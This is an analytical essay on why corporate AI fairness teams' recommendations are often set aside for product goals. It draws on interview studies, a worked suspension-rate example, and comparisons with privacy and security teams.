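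The closures suggest that products gained more than safety research did, at least at first. Microsoft cut Ethics and Society while rushing to release OpenAI's models, and Meta sent most of its Responsible AI staff to build generative AI. Twitter was trying to save money when it cut its team. None of the three companies announced that it was moving the staff to work on catastrophic risk.

Teams working on catastrophic risk have also been closed or moved. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders left, and said it would spread the work across its research groups, which is almost the same explanation other companies gave for closing fairness teams. When Google moved 90 people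 out of DeepMind in 2026, it also moved the staff who tested for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

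## Why do product priorities usually win, and how often?

Suppose a social media platform has 100 million daily users, and each month its software wrongly suspends 1.5 percent of one group of 5 million users and 1 percent of everyone else. The company's fairness team has a fix that would lower the group's rate to 1 percent. But in a trial, the fix cut average use of the platform by 0.2 percent because it held some posts back for a second check.

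The fix would spare 25,000 people a month from wrongful suspension. But they make up only 0.025 percent of all users, so the company-wide rate of wrongful suspensions would fall only from 1.025 percent to 1 percent. A report that rounds to one decimal place would show 1.0 percent both times.

A trial could also miss the benefit. If the company gives the fix to a million users and compares them with another million, it should find about 10,000 wrongful suspensions with the fix and 10,250 without it, a difference that could be chance. Within the group, it should find about 500 with the fix and 750 without it. That difference is far too big to be chance, but the company will see it only if someone splits the results by group.

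The cost is easier to see. If people spend 30 minutes a day on the platform, each now spends 3.6 seconds less, which adds up to 100,000 hours a day. If revenue follows use and the company takes in $10 billion a year, the fix costs $20 million a year, or about $67 for each wrongful suspension it prevents. That might be worth paying, since a suspended user can lose customers or contact with relatives. But nobody at the company has a budget for preventing suspensions, so employees have little reason to do this calculation.

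Suppose the product manager has to raise use by 1 percent this quarter, and the fix would set that target back by a fifth. If promotion depends on launches and growth, engineers who spend a month on the fix will have little to show when they apply. The manager can postpone it without deciding that the 25,000 people don't matter. If the company had a rule that no group's rate could be more than a tenth above the average, the manager would have to include the fix and make up the lost use elsewhere.

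A real manager would also have reasonable doubts. The company might be guessing who belongs to the group, its reviewers might disagree about which suspensions were wrongful, and the fix might leave more abusive accounts on the platform.

### What practitioners report

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mentioned companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI staff often had to work within product teams' schedules and budgets, which left time only for superficial tests. Companies assigned most engineers to building models, so few were free to test them for bias. In some studies, practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources. Start-ups found it especially hard to make time for this work because many were struggling to survive.

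The three-quarters figure is the share of studies that mention the problem, not the share of companies that neglect fairness. A study counts even if only one interviewee raised the problem, and researchers often recruit people who work on responsible AI and want more support for it. More than 120 studies also mentioned a lack of expertise, so some biases may persist because staff don't know how to measure or fix them.

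These complaints go back to the start of the field. Deng and colleagues cite early studies in which teams reacted to outside reports of bias instead of looking for it themselves. One of these studies, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), was based on interviews with 35 practitioners at ten major companies and a survey of 267 more. In 2025, the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed about projects in 23 countries still often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

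Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, and most said they struggled to show what their work achieved. Product staff had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Some practitioners got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out.

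*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) calls employees who work on responsible AI "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have little formal authority and must win colleagues over one at a time. The paper draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and identifies three main obstacles.

The first reason was the launch schedule. Product managers controlled the time and staff, and their leaders wanted frequent releases. They rarely opposed ethics work outright, but one interviewee recalled hearing, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for help only after they had trained a model, when changing direction was expensive.

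Performance measures were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on engagement had to look for proof that letting harmful material spread would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept favouring engagement.

Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried.

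Some product staff saw no need for a fairness team. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult one, because the company already reviewed its launches and such problems "rarely surface", though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but their answers suggest that some fairness teams are not consulted because product managers don't know they exist.

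Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for interviews. Many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may leave out some of the most serious disputes and some of the best-run companies.

### Measuring a problem and getting it fixed

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Fixing a problem may delay a launch or remove a feature, while measuring it rarely disrupts anyone's plans. For one major launch, the team had three months, and an applied scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

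Small groups of users were especially hard to defend. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance from a product team that thought this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix would significantly hurt the product and wasn't needed to avoid legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

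However, product teams may overestimate how much fairness fixes will hurt their products. One of Ali's interviewees often heard that fairness measures would make models less accurate, but did not find this to be true in practice. Some ethics staff at social media companies looked for fixes that would maintain or raise engagement. LinkedIn's re-ranking of job candidates shows that this is possible. If the fix in the launch example had not changed how much people used the product, the manager would have had much less reason to resist it.

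Some ethics staff also accept that product managers should have the last word. One of Ahlawat's interviewees was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought the product manager should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who helped set priorities or knew how their employers set them. One pointed out that a company needs revenue to pay the people who will solve the problem. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies rarely oppose responsible AI, but often neglect it when they have other demands to meet.

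### Why ethics work can stay separate from decisions

Ali and colleagues explain this with decoupling, a theory from the sociology of organisations. An organisation under outside pressure may create policies and jobs that satisfy its critics while its daily work continues much as before. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

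Decoupling can happen when employees ignore a policy, or when they follow it faithfully but it has little effect on the result. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is particularly prone to the second kind, partly because its results are hard to measure. Ahlawat's interviews fit this account. Ethics staff could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but often admitted they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions. In the launch example, the company could require and receive an accurate monthly report on suspensions by group without ever changing its software.

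Product priorities can win even when everyone involved is sincere. The executive who created the policy may believe in it, the fairness team may measure the gap correctly, and the product manager may just be trying to meet a target. Ali's interviewees found most product staff agreeable, although some became defensive or treated the problem as someone else's.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) adds that concerns can disappear at several points, each needing a different remedy. For example, if developers don't recognise a harm when they first define a problem, it recommends involving the affected communities and letting people question the team's assumptions. A test just before launch might miss the harm if the testers don't know what to look for.

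Decoupling describes the gap between policy and results well, but it doesn't explain which findings companies will act on. Researchers and practitioners have offered more specific reasons.

### Testing the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Companies adopt cheap fixes and reject those that reduce use or revenue |
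| Lack of a veto | Findings succeed where reviewers can refuse a launch and fail where they can only advise |
| Late involvement | Advice succeeds early in development and fails close to a deadline |
| Ambiguous measurements | Clear results lead to changes, and executives ask for better studies of unclear ones |
| Fear of liability | Companies avoid measuring bias or writing about it unless the law makes them |
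| Politics | Executives reject even cheap fixes that might anger powerful people |
| Ethics washing | Companies publicise the work but don't let it affect their decisions |
| Reasonable disagreement | Executives accept that there is a problem, explain what is wrong with the remedy and try another |

The **incentives** explanation fits the most cases. Gmail's pronoun block and LinkedIn's re-ranking cost almost nothing, and the companies adopted both. Facebook did not adopt most of the Common Ground proposals, some of which might have slowed its growth. But Google Cloud gave up a chance to enter a market worth billions of dollars, and the reported objections to Facebook's hate speech plan were not about engagement. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because companies rarely publish what a rejected fix would have cost.

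**A veto** helps to explain the Google Cloud decision, because the committee there could turn down a deal. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups called for a veto at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, and wanted any decision to stop a project to be final. Finality matters because Google released its chatbot Bard even though its reviewers could normally refuse a project. Yet LinkedIn and Twitter changed their products without a veto. A veto can also work against fairness researchers, as when Facebook's policy staff reportedly blocked a detector of medical misinformation. And companies may grant vetoes mainly where a refusal would do them little harm, which would make vetoes look more effective than they are.

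A common complaint is that fairness teams are involved too late. Facebook Dating could easily leave out a race filter because nobody was using one yet. But timing doesn't always decide the outcome. Instagram's researchers examined its new suspension thresholds while the company was still preparing them, and their managers reportedly told them to stop. Twitter dropped its photo crops three years after introducing them. Lateness may also result from poor incentives, since a manager whose targets don't include fairness has little reason to ask for advice early.

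**Ambiguous measurements** cause trouble in everyday work. When one of Ali's interviewees recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether their models had to score 80 or 85 percent, and there was often no clear answer. But if ambiguity were the main obstacle, executives would ask for better studies. Twitter did replace a weak test with a better one, but Instagram's managers reportedly ended the research.

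**Fear of liability** would leave little public evidence, so interviews are especially useful. One of Wang's interviewees said that even a weak lawsuit could worry a company, because it might have to hand over embarrassing documents. Another worked at a company that was too afraid of bad publicity to talk about its responsible AI work or make changes that outsiders would notice. Five of the 16 said legal pressure, real or imagined, got in the way of the work, although nearly all said legal compliance was a reason to do it. The law can have both effects, because a company may avoid voluntary tests but carry out compulsory ones, as Meta did for its housing advertisements.

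Politics explains some of Facebook's decisions better than money does. The reported dispute over misinformation models is the clearest example, and fear of a conservative backlash may have counted against the hate speech plan. But political pressure also helped Facebook's fairness team grow in 2018. Such pressure may influence which biases a company studies more than whether it fixes them. The dispute over Bard had no obvious connection to party politics.

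Ethics washing is a poor explanation of Google Cloud's refusal to build credit-scoring software, because a company interested only in its reputation would have announced the decision. It better explains Facebook's civil rights audit, which the company publicised without some of its own researchers' figures. Poor communication inside a large company could also be part of the reason those figures were missing.

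**Reasonable disagreement** also partly explains the hate speech dispute, since the plan had a drawback for women. But it doesn't explain why Facebook rejected most of the plan instead of amending it, or why Google tried to stop "Stochastic Parrots" instead of asking for corrections.

Several explanations can apply to the same decision. In the hate speech case, an executive might have been worried about women, conservatives and bad publicity at once. But incentives seem to determine what happens when nobody intervenes, while vetoes, legal duties and public pressure explain many of the exceptions. The evidence is limited to a few publicised cases, and executives rarely record all their reasons.

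### What privacy and security teams have that fairness teams lack

Like fairness teams, privacy teams ask for work that can delay a launch, but product teams find them harder to ignore. In 2021, for example, Google reviewed all its projects for privacy but only encouraged employees to seek an ethics review. Privacy also came first in all four surveys of practitioners' priorities that Deng and colleagues reviewed, which fits the strong influence of privacy law.

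Product priorities are less likely to win when the law requires a fairness fix. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that if a single lawyer declares something a legal requirement, it "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". The product manager in the launch example would then have to make the fix before release, whatever its effect on a growth target.

Most of Ali's interviewees described their companies' ethics work as informal or contrasted it with the established checks for privacy and security. The few whose companies required assessments at the start of development generally approved of them. They thought a checklist could bring in an expert who would ask harder questions, though they did not expect it to fix a problem by itself.

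Some fairness staff have relied on the privacy team's authority, which earlier research cited by Ahlawat and colleagues calls "piggybacking". That research drew on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners. One data scientist worked at a company that had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. The data scientist's team got the privacy team to add fairness questions to a form that every product team already had to complete before a launch. Employees elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness. A product manager in the same research also started with small additions to privacy procedures. Both still wanted a separate fairness process eventually, and the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last.

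Piggybacking means every product team is asked the question, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the answer. A team could report on the form that its software wrongly suspends 1.5 percent of one group and 1 percent of everyone else, and the company could still launch it unchanged.

Another advantage for security teams is that their problems are often easier to define. After a break-in, a company can usually find a flaw and repair it, but a fairness gap is much easier to dispute. A law that simply required companies to "address bias" might therefore achieve less than one that required them to protect passwords.

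Privacy also shows how compulsory work can become a formality. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that technology companies have shaped the meaning of privacy law. European law, for example, lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" without defining these in much detail. Company lawyers and compliance staff therefore define them, often in ways that suit their employer, and create policies and paperwork to show compliance. Regulators and judges may then accept the paperwork as evidence of compliance, and eventually as compliance itself, even if people's privacy is no better protected.

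Companies could end up satisfying fairness law with paperwork too. New York's audit rule for hiring software already makes this possible, while the numerical limits in Meta's housing settlement were harder to satisfy that way. Legal backing also reduces the need for ethics entrepreneurs without removing it, since privacy and security teams still depend on individual employees who persuade colleagues to take the work seriously.

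### How often do companies set findings aside?

Nobody knows what share of fairness findings companies set aside, because no large technology company has published a list of every recommendation its fairness staff made and what happened to each one. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people involved in checking AI systems, notes that companies don't usually disclose the results of their internal audits, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether the companies act on the recommendations.

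Ali and colleagues report that 80 percent of the auditors who took part in the survey had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This figure doesn't show what share of recommendations companies set aside. Suppose ten auditors make 20 recommendations each, and eight of them have at least one rejected. Companies could have set aside as few as 8 of the 200 recommendations, or 4 percent, if each of the eight had just one rejected, or as many as 160, or 80 percent, if the eight had all of theirs rejected.

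The sample was also small and mixed. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit, and only 12 of those said they had worked as in-house auditors. Others were contractors or independent researchers, whom a company may find easier to ignore.

Google's and Microsoft's counts of their reviews show how much work reviewers did, but not how often product teams followed their advice. The study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms doesn't show this either, because many of the campaigns were not about findings by company staff.

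Leaks make rejections look more common than they are. Employees usually have more reason to call a reporter when managers ignore their warning than when their suggestion leads to a small correction. Suppose a company receives 1,000 recommendations, adopts 800 and rejects 200. If reporters hear about one in ten of the rejections and one in a hundred of the adoptions, they will know of 20 rejections and 8 adoptions. Their readers could reasonably conclude that the company rejects 71 percent of recommendations, when it actually rejects 20 percent.

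Company reports have the opposite problem. The same company could truthfully describe 80 of its successes and none of its refusals. Employees who publish research or give talks about their work also have reason to choose projects that went well. Adding the leaked cases to the published ones doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how many of each are missing.

Even a complete list of recommendations and their outcomes would be hard to interpret. Facebook adopted one part of its researchers' hate speech plan and rejected the rest, so a company might count the plan as adopted while the researchers counted it as set aside. Recommendations also differ in importance. A company that accepted 95 changes to the wording of help pages and rejected five changes to its main ranking model would have an adoption rate of 95 percent, but users might notice little difference.

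Staff may also leave out recommendations they expect managers to reject. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics professionals narrowed their requests because they anticipated how product teams would respond. One of Wang's interviewees said of their team, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." Asking for less may be a sensible way to get something done, but it reduces refusals without making products fairer. Suppose a company's products have 100 serious biases and staff find 40 of them. If staff recommend fixes only for the ten they think managers will accept, and eight are adopted, the company has followed 80 percent of the advice but fixed 8 percent of the biases.

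The interviews support the narrower claim that the product team usually gets its way when a fairness fix would delay a launch or set back a product's main goal, and no law or public scandal forces the company to act. Practitioners at many companies have described this since at least 2019. They don't give a percentage, and they say little about easy fixes that product teams accept without an argument.

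A company could provide better evidence by recording each recommendation when staff first make it, with the number of people affected, the expected cost, the decision and the result a year later. An outside auditor would need to check the list, because managers could raise the adoption rate by adding trivial suggestions or discouraging difficult ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that the law require companies to disclose key parts of their audit findings for review by other experts. Those experts would learn more of what companies knew, but a full count would also need to include recommendations staff made outside formal audits.
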